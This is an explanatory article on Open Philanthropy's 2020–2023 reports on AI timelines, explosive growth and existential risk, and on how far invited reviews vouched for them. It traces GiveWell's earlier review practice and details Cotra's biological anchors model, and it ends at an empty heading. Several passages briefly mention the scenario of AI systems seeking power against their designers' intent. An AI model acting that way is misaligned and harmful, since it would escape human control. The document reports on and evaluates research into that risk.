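# Funder-commissioned reports on AI risk and the outside reviews that vouched for them

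## What these reports are and what a review can vouch for

Between 2020 and 2023 Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaking foundation, published a series of long reports on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). They cover when AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive, whether it could make the economy grow many times faster than it does now, and whether AI systems that gain power over people could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The foundation's own staff wrote the reports. It asked outside economists, philosophers, AI researchers and others for written reviews and put many of them online, in some cases with the author's replies. Few of the reports went through an academic journal, so a reader who can't check the neuroscience or the growth theory alone has to rely heavily on those reviews.

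### Why a funder wanted answers

Most of the money that Open Philanthropy gives away comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The organisation began as a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and, according to GiveWell (2017), became independent in June 2017. For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The organisation was still called Open Philanthropy when the reports appeared. It took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, by which time it was advising a wider set of donors. In its press release that day, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had directed more than $4 billion since its founding, and that donors other than Good Ventures had supplied more than $100 million in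 2024.

A foundation that is free to choose its causes has to compare very unlike things. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and led it for years, used farm animals as an example in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He pointed out that anyone who gives a chicken even a few per cent of the moral importance of a human being will find farm animal welfare an outstanding cause, while anyone who gives the chicken almost none will rank the cause far lower. Data on things like cage sizes cannot settle that disagreement.

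For AI, the debatable question is partly when it will reach a given level. The foundation's staff wrote about *transformative AI*, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as great as that of the Industrial Revolution, and about *AI timelines*, probability distributions over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives. If transformative AI is likely within twenty years, money saved for later may come too late to help make it safe. If it is a century away, a funder can save the money or spend it on malaria instead. The size of the danger matters as much as the date, since a funder would have much less to do if transformative AI arrived early but carried little risk. Open Philanthropy explained in one of the reports that a working timeline helps it set priorities between its causes.

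Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that the foundation had chosen in 2018 to hold money in reserve until it had more confidence in its choice of causes. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, he reported over $200 million in recommended grants for 2019. He repeated that more than half of all available capital might well go to giving aimed at the long-run future of civilisation, and he called the research behind the reports crucial to deciding how to split the money.

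But the foundation was already funding AI work. Its largest AI grant of 2018 launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 was above 10%, and when he announced the new research in the review of 2018, he gave a belief like this as an example of what it would examine. The staff were therefore testing views that their employer had already acted on and that had a bearing on much larger future grants. Employees in that position have an obvious reason to get the answer right, but also a reason to conclude that their employer was right. Karnofsky's plan addressed this problem by inviting outsiders to argue with the foundation's reasoning, which he wanted to make easier to criticise. He said it would be a major benefit if either side changed its mind, but he did not describe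 outside critics as people who would certify the result.

### The reports

The foundation called this work "worldview investigations". Here, a *worldview report* means a long report in which a funder works out an answer to a broad question that its grantmaking depends on. In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations* (2022), Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the foundation, asked for a fairly thorough treatment of the question and a tentative best guess, with explicit probabilities, based on everything the author knows. He advised writers to be bold and to reach a number even though it would be "unjustified in many ways" and need revision.

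The main reports on AI, with the question each set out to answer, are these:

- Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, June: what does the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BCE suggest about its future?
- Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, September: how fast a computer would be enough, given the right software, to do what a brain does?
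- Cotra (2020), *Draft report on AI timelines*, September: when will someone be able to afford the computation to train a transformative AI, judging from biological anchors (quantities taken from biology, such as the computation done by a brain)?
- Davidson, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*, March 2021: what does the history of other technologies suggest about the date, leaving aside the technical details of AI?
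- Carlsmith (2021), *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, April: how likely is it that AI systems will gain power in ways their designers did not intend, with catastrophic results?
- Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, June: could gross world product grow by more than 30% a year before 2100?
- Davidson, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, January 2023: once AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, how long until it can automate all of them?

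The foundation's employees wrote the seven reports above, but it also paid outsiders for some work under the same label. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* reproduces the note on a grant of $188,558 to Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI.

None of the seven questions belongs to a single academic field, which partly explains why they fit poorly in journals. Karnofsky wrote in the review of 2019 that the analysts had to learn several literatures while knowing they would "never be truly expert in any of them", and that they spent much of their time getting feedback from people who were. Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote the brain report, has a doctorate in philosophy. In Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary for general readers, he warned, "I'm not a neuroscientist, and the science here is very far from settled."

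The reports' length also made them hard to review. Muehlhauser estimated that the five reports on timelines and growth published by mid-2021 totaled about 1,185 pages, or 355,000 words, including appendices. The power-seeking report is short by comparison, at about 90 pages. He had come to think that one-off papers of under a hundred pages seldom go deep enough to persuade anyone on questions this large, or to give later work a foundation. A reader of his post objected that researchers normally publish small pieces one at a time, so that others can test each before anyone builds on it. Muehlhauser granted that progress can come in small steps but thought it almost never does when different authors build on each other's short papers, because so much of the context stays in the first author's head. He may be right about how such work gets written, but the objection still matters for reviewing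 it, since an expert who agrees to review several hundred pages is likely to test the main steps and take much of the rest on trust.

Several of the reports also came out as drafts. Ajeya Cotra asked readers not to share key graphs from hers on social media, and warned that many of its input numbers were still in flux and that it might well contain errors. She added that its conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view". Carlsmith likewise described the views in his power-seeking draft as personal, rough and unstable. By October 2024, Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, a guide to these reports and later essays, said that the foundation had no institutional view on AI because its staff and grantees often disagree. Yet Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, had listed Cotra's draft among the year's completed work on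 topics relevant to future funding. The foundation's name on a report is good evidence that the question mattered to its grantmaking, but much weaker evidence that anyone besides the author endorsed the answer.

### Four jobs for a review

Readers who cannot check a work themselves look for a *certification device*, meaning anything that gives them a reason to trust it. The familiar example is acceptance by a journal, which rests on *peer review*, in which an independent editor chooses expert assessors and accepts or rejects the work on their advice. How well peer review works is a separate empirical question. The worldview reports relied mostly on *invited review*, in which the author or the funder chose an expert to assess the work, and the expert could not block publication.

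Both kinds of review get credit for several jobs, and that credit is easier to judge one job at a time. A review can filter out bad work, improve a draft, signal to outsiders that the work is sound, and record disagreement.

An invited reviewer has no power to reject a report, so any filtering of the worldview reports took place inside the foundation. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) mentioned that she had posted her draft "after an internal review process". Some of that feedback later became public. David Roodman, who wrote the report on long-run growth, had reviewed her work in April 2020, five months before she posted it, and a forum post of September 2022, *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, announced that his comments had been added to a public folder of reviews. It is harder to tell how strict the internal process was. In his review of 2020, Karnofsky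 mentioned "a number of reports" on the likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades, three of them publicly available. This suggests that others stayed private, though not necessarily because of their quality.

Improving a draft needs no such power, and can happen entirely in private. It also overlaps with consultation, which readers can easily mistake for review. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the brain report. One was Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, and the foundation published its notes of their talk as *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020). They discussed Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase a unit of information. In one of his four methods, Carlsmith used this principle and the brain's energy consumption to put an upper bound on the brain's computation. Kaplan's help on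 that point is little evidence of whether he would have accepted the other three methods or the final estimate. An expert named in the acknowledgements has therefore not necessarily endorsed the report. The published notes at least let readers see what each expert discussed. In its early years the foundation released notes from nearly every such conversation, but by Coefficient Giving's account it gave up the practice as it grew.

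A review serves as certification when the reviewer tells outsiders that a work is sound, which here can mean that its reasoning is good or that its conclusions are right. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on AI risk, was one of the people the foundation asked to review the power-seeking report. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he called the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned". He agreed that the chance of catastrophe by 2070 was at least 5%, but argued that this figure was much too low. A reader who learns only that he reviewed the report favourably will probably conclude, wrongly, that he accepted its estimate. The range of subjects involved also limits what a reviewer can vouch for. An economist, for example, can vouch for a growth model without being able to say whether AI will ever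 do the work that the model assigns to it.

Recording disagreement matters most to readers who want to know where a conclusion is weakest. An appendix to Tom Davidson's report on explosive growth links to reviews by economists and to his exchanges with some of the sceptical ones. Readers who don't follow the links may mistake the list of reviews for an endorsement, because they won't see which economists did not believe the report. The record also has gaps where reviewers prefer privacy. For example, an academic economist who reviewed the power-seeking report declined to let the foundation publish the comments in its usual format.

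Which of these jobs a given review can do depends on how someone set it up. Five questions bring out most of the differences.

| Question | What turns on the answer |
|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers? | An author or funder can favour people who already share the report's premises, even without meaning to. |
| Who pays them? | A fee can buy a closer reading. It can also make a reviewer reluctant to offend the payer, as can a salary or a grant. |
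| Can they block publication? | If not, they can advise the author but cannot filter. |
| Does anyone publish their comments? | Without the text, outsiders cannot tell praise from dissent. |
| Does the author answer? | A reply shows which objections the author accepted and which remain open. |

Soares's review does well on the last two. The full text is public, with Carlsmith's replies and some quick rejoinders from Soares inserted. The foundation had approached Soares, and he had no power to stop the report. The funding is a concern, because the foundation was supporting his institute. Karnofsky's review of 2019 lists continued support for it among the year's highlights. Soares still disagreed in public, but he argued that the danger was greater than Carlsmith had estimated, which if anything strengthens the case for grants to institutes like his. His candour is therefore poor evidence of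 how freely a grantee would tell the foundation that it worried too much.

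## How the practice began: GiveWell and Open Philanthropy before 2020

Open Philanthropy inherited its way of publishing research from GiveWell. GiveWell recommends charities to donors who seldom have time to investigate for themselves, so most of its readers had to take its word, as most readers of the AI reports later would. In its plan for the year, GiveWell (2010) listed "research vetting" among the areas it could improve, meaning tough criticism from people with relevant experience and credentials. It also wanted its research to have more credibility ("who endorses it"), which can call for different reviewers than vetting does.

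### Twenty-five outside reviews

Starting in July 2010, GiveWell sent reviewers five kinds of written assignments. Some reviewers compared its summary of a subject, such as HIV/AIDS, with the research literature. Others judged its criteria, checked how it had applied them to a random selection of charities, or examined its report on a single charity. The fifth assignment gave the reviewer a set number of hours to choose a charity, with or without GiveWell's help.

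GiveWell (2021) lists 25 completed reviews, all from 2010 and 2011. GiveWell volunteers, most of them students or recent graduates, wrote 16 of these. GiveWell (2011) counted the volunteers as external because they were not donors, board members or staff, and said the exercise gave it "a window into how they think". One volunteer, Wendy Knight, finished a review in late January 2011 and joined the staff in February. A reviewer who might want a job has a reason to be lenient, but Knight's review was fairly searching. She pointed out that of the three trials behind a programme of nurse visits to new mothers, no two had found the same significant benefit.

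The reviewers with more relevant backgrounds also mostly approved, but some of their objections concerned the method. In excerpts that GiveWell published, Matthew Bonds called its summary on HIV/AIDS excellent but complained that it left out two large effects of the disease, further infections and the loss of productive workers. David Jinkins noticed that GiveWell gave priority to programmes that appeared in two published sources, one of which covered only health. As a result, every priority programme was a health programme. Laura Freschi, of the blog Aid Watch, thought the criteria were sound but could not say whether GiveWell had picked the right programmes, because she did not specialise in any of the sectors.

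Tobias Pfutze, an assistant professor of economics, spent about ten hours on an assignment to find the best charity. In return, GiveWell arranged a $2,500 donation to the charity he chose. The money came from Dario Amodei, who reappears below as one of Karnofsky's advisers on AI. Pfutze found GiveWell's website by far the most helpful of those he used and agreed with most of its conclusions. But he gave the whole sum to Living Goods, which GiveWell did not recommend, because he put more weight on what the charity might achieve if everything went well. GiveWell published his reasoning and a follow-up conversation, but kept its own view. Readers could see where an informed outsider disagreed with GiveWell, which a testimonial would not have shown.

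### What the reviewers missed

GiveWell's top-ranked charity in this period was VillageReach, which worked on vaccine delivery in Mozambique. According to its February 2011 self-evaluation, GiveWell had directed just over $1.5 million to its top-rated charities in the previous year, including more than $1.1 million to VillageReach. Part of the evidence for VillageReach was that vaccination rates had risen more in Cabo Delgado province, where it worked, than in Niassa province, where it did not.

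The assignment for charity reviews included looking for other explanations of any pattern that GiveWell offered as evidence, with a rise in vaccination rates as the example. Robert Mundy, a recent graduate, reviewed the VillageReach report in October 2010. He mentioned the doubt about whether Niassa was a good comparison but judged the top rating well supported. He also said he could assess a survey's rigour only by "some very basic markers". A year later Ju Min Kim, a postdoctoral researcher in theoretical physics, called the evidence of impact excellent.

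GiveWell's own staff found the weaknesses. In a later post, GiveWell acknowledged that vaccination had also risen a great deal in Niassa without any help from VillageReach, and that it had no record of asking why. Growing government interest in vaccination could have produced much of the improvement. GiveWell had also copied a chart of vaccine shortages from the charity's evaluation without asking for the data behind it. When it requested the data in September 2011, it found that many records were missing for nearly half of 2006, the year when shortages had seemed almost to disappear. It still thought VillageReach might have been mainly responsible for the gains, but with less confidence than before. In a comment on the post, a donor reported asking VillageReach the same question about Niassa in late 2009, before making a gift.

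These reviews were a weak check, at least where the reviewer lacked the training to test the evidence. In January 2018, FIECON, a health economics consultancy working unpaid, provided a much more demanding one. It built its own model of the cost-effectiveness of mosquito nets, with a different structure and different sources, and got results similar to GiveWell's. That agreement is far better evidence for GiveWell's estimate than a reviewer's opinion that the estimate looks reasonable.

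### Why GiveWell stopped asking

GiveWell never made outside review its top priority for staff time. Karnofsky (2011), in *GiveWell's plan for 2011*, ranked it below finding more charities and raising money, and expected to improve it with little effort. In its self-evaluation that month, GiveWell said it was not fully satisfied with the number or credibility of its reviews and promised to "secure the most impressive testimonials we can". A reader objected that choosing testimonials was marketing, and said that publishing every formal review would be more credible.

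By August 2013 GiveWell was no longer actively seeking outside reviews of its research, for reasons it gave in *External evaluation of our research* (2013). No other organisation did very similar work, so it was unclear who was qualified to judge it. Good development economists were the obvious candidates, but most had little time, and those most interested in practical aid often had ties to a particular charity or programme. Reviewers also needed a lot of guidance, which staff had to rewrite when the research changed. Paying reviewers might bias them in GiveWell's favour, but unpaid reviewers had limited time to give.

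GiveWell also thought that it was getting better criticism without asking for it. Scholars of deworming had argued with its analysis before and after publication, and a reader, David Barry, had examined its cost-effectiveness estimates in depth. GiveWell may have been right about the value of such critics, but they choose what to look at, and nobody is responsible for the parts that don't interest them. GiveWell later returned to inviting criticism. It held a contest for critiques in 2022, has hired consultants to examine particular questions, and has set up a council of people already familiar with its work (GiveWell, 2024).

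### Publishing what experts said

Meanwhile, GiveWell had also begun publishing notes of its conversations with experts, a practice Open Philanthropy took over. As more experts agreed to talk, readers could no longer trace GiveWell's beliefs from documents alone. At first staff sometimes asked for permission to publish only after a call, and a couple of people complained that they had spoken frankly and now felt ambushed. GiveWell's *Sharing notes from conversations* describes the later procedure, in which staff asked before the call, sent the expert the notes afterwards, and let the expert correct them, keep parts confidential or forbid publication. Good Ventures' *Notes from Key Conversations* sets out the same rules.

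The veto made experts willing to take part, but it also meant that an expert could call a line of research foolish on the phone and then remove the comment from the notes.

GiveWell announced in *Notes from Research Conversations* that it would publish such notes less often from October 2023, since its pages on individual grants now explained its reasoning. Open Philanthropy had already stopped aiming for full disclosure. It argued in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that sharing nearly everything suited GiveWell, which exists to advise the public, but was no longer the right goal for a funder that mainly had to make good grants.

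### Reasoning transparency

If a foundation won't publish everything, it has to decide what a reader most needs. Luke Muehlhauser tried to answer that in a memo called *Reasoning Transparency*, which Muehlhauser (2017) published on 1 December of that year. In it he wanted a reader to be able to work out how far a document should change their mind. He asked authors to do three main things:

- open with a summary of the main conclusions, linked to the passages that argue for them;
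- say which considerations matter most to those conclusions;
- say how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have for it.

The last request departs furthest from academic custom. Muehlhauser listed many kinds of support, including careful study of papers the author feels qualified to assess, a quick skim of papers the author can barely assess, and a general intuition about how the world works. A scientific paper might cite the same source in the same way in all these cases. He praised phrases like "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", and he had warned in one of his own reports that his estimates of research costs came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. He also wanted readers to learn about an author's expertise, biases and conflicts of interest. His model was GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which had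 125 endnotes, though he thought this much documentation would take most analysts more effort than it was worth.

Some of these disclosures make a work easier to check. In a report on treatments for insomnia, Muehlhauser said he was 70% confident that he had missed fewer than five systematic reviews of a defined type, which anyone with library access could test. When an author admits that a number is a guess, readers know to rely on it less but have nothing to test. In both cases, only the author has vouched for the work. GiveWell had been open about its evidence on VillageReach, but the weaknesses stayed in the analysis until someone asked for the raw data.

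Muehlhauser's own report on consciousness, which considered which animals have experiences and so might matter morally, shows how far candour can go. It contains a table of probabilities that various species are conscious. Beside the numbers he warned that he had little reason to think his judgments well calibrated, and that he had only limited insight into why his brain had produced these figures rather than others. He also named four assumptions that he did not try to defend at length:

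- physicalism (everything about the mind is physical);
- functionalism (what makes a state conscious is what it does, whatever it is made of);
- illusionism (consciousness as people usually conceive of it is a kind of illusion);
- fuzziness (no sharp line separates conscious things from the rest).

He had held all four views before he began, and he held them more firmly after studying the arguments. He told readers that this could mean either that the arguments were good or that he, like nearly everyone else, was subject to confirmation bias. Because he disclosed these views, a philosopher who rejects functionalism knows at once to discount the table. Other readers can't tell from the disclosure how much to discount it, and would want that philosopher's assessment.

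The foundation also published probabilities that came from a statistical model. Muehlhauser quoted David Roodman, who had estimated the chance of an extreme solar storm at 0.70% per decade, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 11.6%. A critic could rerun Roodman's model or dispute its form. The later AI reports mix the two kinds of number, often in a single calculation.

### The first views on AI

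Open Philanthropy's early statements on AI relied heavily on private judgment. It published its first report on the risks of advanced AI in 2015, while deciding whether to make the subject a priority, and later described the report as a "shallow investigation". In an early piece of writing cited in Muehlhauser's memo, the foundation claimed it was not clear that anyone could build an advanced AI agent free of the problems discussed in *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The foundation explained in a footnote that its reasoning could not easily be summarised and was based on reading and many informal conversations.

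Karnofsky replaced the 2015 report with *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. He pointed to the rapid progress of deep learning, a general approach that trains large networks of simple units on data. He thought a few such methods might bring fast progress across a very wide range of intellectual tasks, and connected this with the idea that the human brain may reuse a small set of algorithms. Considerations like these informed his figure of more than 10% by 2036. In Muehlhauser's memo, Open Philanthropy said its staff held the figure of at least 10% within 20 years with "moderate robustness" and a figure of at least 1% with "high robustness". Muehlhauser called this a key premise in the case for making AI a priority. In a separate report on timelines, he had given his own 70% confidence interval for high-level machine intelligence as roughly 10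 to 120 years away.

Karnofsky disclosed that the technical advisers he had talked with most about AI were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He called them close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and argument to do as much good as possible. All three were relatively junior researchers. He wrote that they were not a representative sample of the field and that relying too heavily on their thinking carried risks. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he listed three related subjects on which his views had shifted fairly dramatically: the importance of risks from AI, the promise of effective altruism's ideas and people, and how much weight to give to metrics and feedback when judging an idea.

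This was good reasoning transparency, but it didn't let outsiders fully check the forecast for themselves. Amodei and Olah went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, so Karnofsky had picked reasonable judges of the technology, and critics would later complain that the foundation's dates for transformative AI were too late rather than too early. But a sceptical reader in 2016 could not have known how good the advisers' judgment was. That reader knew that friends from one movement had informed the forecast, that the forecast helped justify large grants, and that much of the reasoning had taken place in conversation. To persuade such a reader, the foundation would have to set out its argument step by step so that outsiders could criticise it, and then find outsiders who knew enough to do so.

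Open Philanthropy first offered questions of this kind to others, mainly researchers, in a list published in March 2017, *Technical and philosophical questions that might affect our grantmaking* (Muehlhauser, 2017). It then began working on such questions itself, as part of an effort to reach firmer views on its causes, which it announced in its plans for 2019. The analysts who did this work became known as the worldview investigations team.

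The team usually spent more than a year on an investigation, and a good deal of that went to collecting expert reviews before publication. GiveWell had judged in 2013 that it could not spare staff to collect such reviews. The new team had fewer documents to get reviewed, and each dealt with a question that would stay open for years, so getting reviews probably seemed more worthwhile. It still had to find qualified reviewers without a stake in the answer, but many of the people who had thought hardest about the question already knew the foundation or took its money.

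## 2020: the biological anchors report circulates as a draft

Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines was the team's main attempt to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra later recalled working on it mainly from May 2019, three months after the release of the language model GPT-2, to July 2020, a month after GPT-3 was released.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) asks when an AI project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single trained system that would amount to transformative AI (TAI) once people ran many copies of it. This is a narrower question than when TAI will arrive, since researchers might find a cheaper route than training one enormous model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary on which Cotra gave detailed feedback, therefore describes her date as a "soft upper bound".

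### How fast is a brain?

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and used biology to roughly estimate how much computation training a machine version would need. She first needed a figure for how much computation a brain does, which she took from the brain report that Joseph Carlsmith was writing at the same foundation.

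Carlsmith approached the question in four ways. The most direct was to count the signals crossing the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a signal crosses each of them between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the whole brain takes roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The second method started with a part of the brain whose job machines can already do roughly as well, such as the retina, and scaled up the machine's computation to the whole brain. The third was the upper bound from energy use on which he consulted Jared Kaplan, and the fourth started from how much information the brain can move around. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the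 chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%.

For the report, Carlsmith spoke with people who knew parts of the subject better than he did. Open Philanthropy lists two conversations under AI risk for January 2019 that were probably among these, one with Adam Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and one with Stephen Larson, who co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate a small worm in software. These experts could correct Carlsmith's facts about neurons, but the hardest step was deciding how much of the detail a computer could safely leave out, and neuroscientists do not agree on that.

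Carlsmith's report came out in the same month as Cotra's, so anyone who reviewed her work before then could not consult a published version of its most important input.

### From the brain to a training run

Knowing how fast a brain runs does not tell anyone how much computation it takes to train one. Cotra treated training as a long series of trials, each giving the model some experience and some indication of how well it did. Her formula was:

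training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs in a *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A model that reads processes about three or four words in that time. H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. The rest, K × P^α, is the number of trials, which grows with P, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs a little over six times as many trials.

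Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected engineers in 2020 to do somewhat worse than natural selection. She estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, from the fairly steady ratio of operations to parameters in neural networks of the time. F therefore affects the training requirement both directly and through the number of parameters, and Cotra estimated that a tenfold change in F changes the requirement about a hundredfold. The range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ in Carlsmith's first method thus becomes a range of seven or eight orders of magnitude in the computation needed for training.

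Cotra called H, the horizon length, her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that handles customer service calls mostly has to learn to write sensible English, and a word or two is enough to show whether it is improving. Other abilities, such as picking up a new skill quickly, may take months or years to show their value, as they did when natural selection shaped them over whole generations. Cotra couldn't settle which case applied, so she used three anchors, with short, medium and long horizons. In the middle of the medium range, a trial lasts about 3 × 10⁴ subjective seconds, or about nine hours. Epoch AI gives a central estimate for this anchor of about 3 × 10³⁴ operations, or roughly 10¹⁴ such trials.

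The genome anchor uses the same formula, but with trials that last years and only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes (under a billion). The other two anchors do not use the formula. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second by the 10⁹ seconds in the first 32 years of life. She then multiplied the result by about 1,000, a number she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", partly because existing models already needed far more data than a person ever sees. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

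For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the total computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm and performed 10⁴ operations a second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra saw ways engineers might improve on evolution but did not adjust the estimate for them, and said she had spent the least time thinking about this hypothesis.

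| Anchor | What it takes to train a transformative model | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback in hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
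| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model with feedback in months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems computed over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | none | 10% |

The central estimates for the genome and the medium horizon come from Epoch AI, and the rest of the table comes from Cotra's text. Epoch AI swaps the weights for the short and long horizons, giving 15% for the short and 20% for the long. Cotra gave feedback but evidently missed the error, although the weights were hers.

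### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra called the weights debatable and dependent on intuitions that differ from person to person, and did not claim to have derived them from data. She began with the two anchors that required the most computation, giving a 90% chance that no more computation than evolution used would be needed, and an 80% chance that no more than the long-horizon estimate would be. She then assigned weights totaling 65% to the four anchors that required less, one by one. The weights on the long-horizon and evolution anchors were what remained.

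Cotra argued most fully for the 10% probability she gave to none of the anchors being enough. She pointed to AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ operations, which by her figures is fewer than animal nervous systems perform in one second, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals could. Evolution also used much larger populations than an engineer would need, and a very noisy signal of success. She thought 25% was defensible but did not see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

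Cotra also reasoned that if 10²³ operations or slightly more were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic effect. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's level and reduced the probability of everything up to 10²⁷. In one passage of the draft she reported that this step had removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, but a few pages later she described the reduction as almost a factor of two. That anchor has only 5% of the weight, so the difference hardly affects the result, but a copy-editor or patient referee would have queried it.

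As a rough check on the framework, Cotra worked out that it implied the models of 2020 were substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She found this not obviously inconsistent with what those models could do. The check is weak because there is no agreed way to compare the abilities of language models and animals.

### From a requirement to a date

All of these estimates assume the algorithms of 2020. To get a date, Cotra had to forecast when someone could pay for that much computation, and she used three trends. Epoch AI summarises them as follows:

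- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest country.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed about every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.

Cotra based the ceiling on spending on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She supposed that a country might devote 1% of its output to AI for five years and spend a fifth of the total on the final training run, so the run would cost 1% of one year's output. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed slower algorithmic progress, with the compute required halving every three and a half years.

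The first two trends raise the amount of computation a project can buy, and the third reduces the amount needed for a given result. Together they determine *effective compute*, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For each anchor, the model gives the probability that effective compute will meet the requirement by a given year. Cotra then averaged these probabilities using the weights. In the 10% of cases where no anchor is enough, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

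The model gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model probably overestimated the probability for the near future, when regulation or other unforeseen obstacles might intervene, and underestimated it for the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found other routes.

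Cotra's forecast depended heavily on its inputs, which the median alone did not show. She also ran the model with conservative and aggressive settings. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports, from the last part of her draft, that the probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% with the conservative settings, 18% with her best guess and 45% with the aggressive settings. For 2100 the three figures were 60%, 80% and 90%, and the conservative median was 2090. In the model, transformative AI this century was likely under every setting, but the chance of it within sixteen years, which mattered more to a foundation deciding how fast to spend, varied by a factor of more than twenty.

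Cotra's best guess for 2036 was consistent with Holden Karnofsky's 2016 figure of more than 10%, but did not independently confirm it. She wrote that her report grew out of discussions with two of the foundation's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, though it represented neither man's views. Amodei was also one of the three friends whose thinking had informed Karnofsky's figure.

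David Roodman's growth model, published that June, offered a more independent comparison because it used no information about brains or computers. Roodman took a model in which growth tends to speed up as the economy gets bigger and fitted it to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BCE. Its median path reached infinity in about 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, he concluded that the model must fail at some point, but he also took the result as a reason not to assume that growth will stay near its recent rate.

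### Four documents in a shared folder

Cotra posted the report in September 2020 as a Google Drive folder on LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers who work on AI risk. The folder held the report in four Google documents, along with appendices, a Python notebook that ran the model, and spreadsheets with the conservative, best-guess and aggressive forecasts. A blank template let readers enter their own numbers. Ought, a research organisation, had connected the model to its forecasting platform, where readers could also see what others had entered.

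A reader who distrusted one of Cotra's judgments could therefore change it and see how far the date moved. Few journal articles in 2020 let readers do this. But for the judgments themselves, such as the weights, a reader could only replace Cotra's intuition with another.

The notice at the head of the report described it as "a work in progress" that the foundation might still edit substantially. The foundation was making it public to gather feedback, inform the effective altruism community and let outsiders build on it. According to the notice, the foundation had not officially published the report or written a blog post about it because it was unfinished, and asked readers not to share the graphs for the same reason. *Draft report on AI timelines*, the forum post, added that Cotra had written most of the text before July and had not yet fully incorporated the comments she had received since.

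The report never seems to have been finalized. The host of AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview released that May, still introduced it as a draft. In 2022, Epoch AI described it as more than 200 pages long and "still just a draft". Cotra changed her forecast that August and published the change in a new forum post. Open Philanthropy later listed the report among its staff's key writings, dated 2020, without mentioning that it was a draft.

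The disclaimers let the foundation correct mistakes, but they also left outsiders unsure who endorsed the numbers, and many drew their own conclusions. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that as late as 2020 the foundation's position on timelines had seemed to centre on Cotra's estimate.

### Roodman's review

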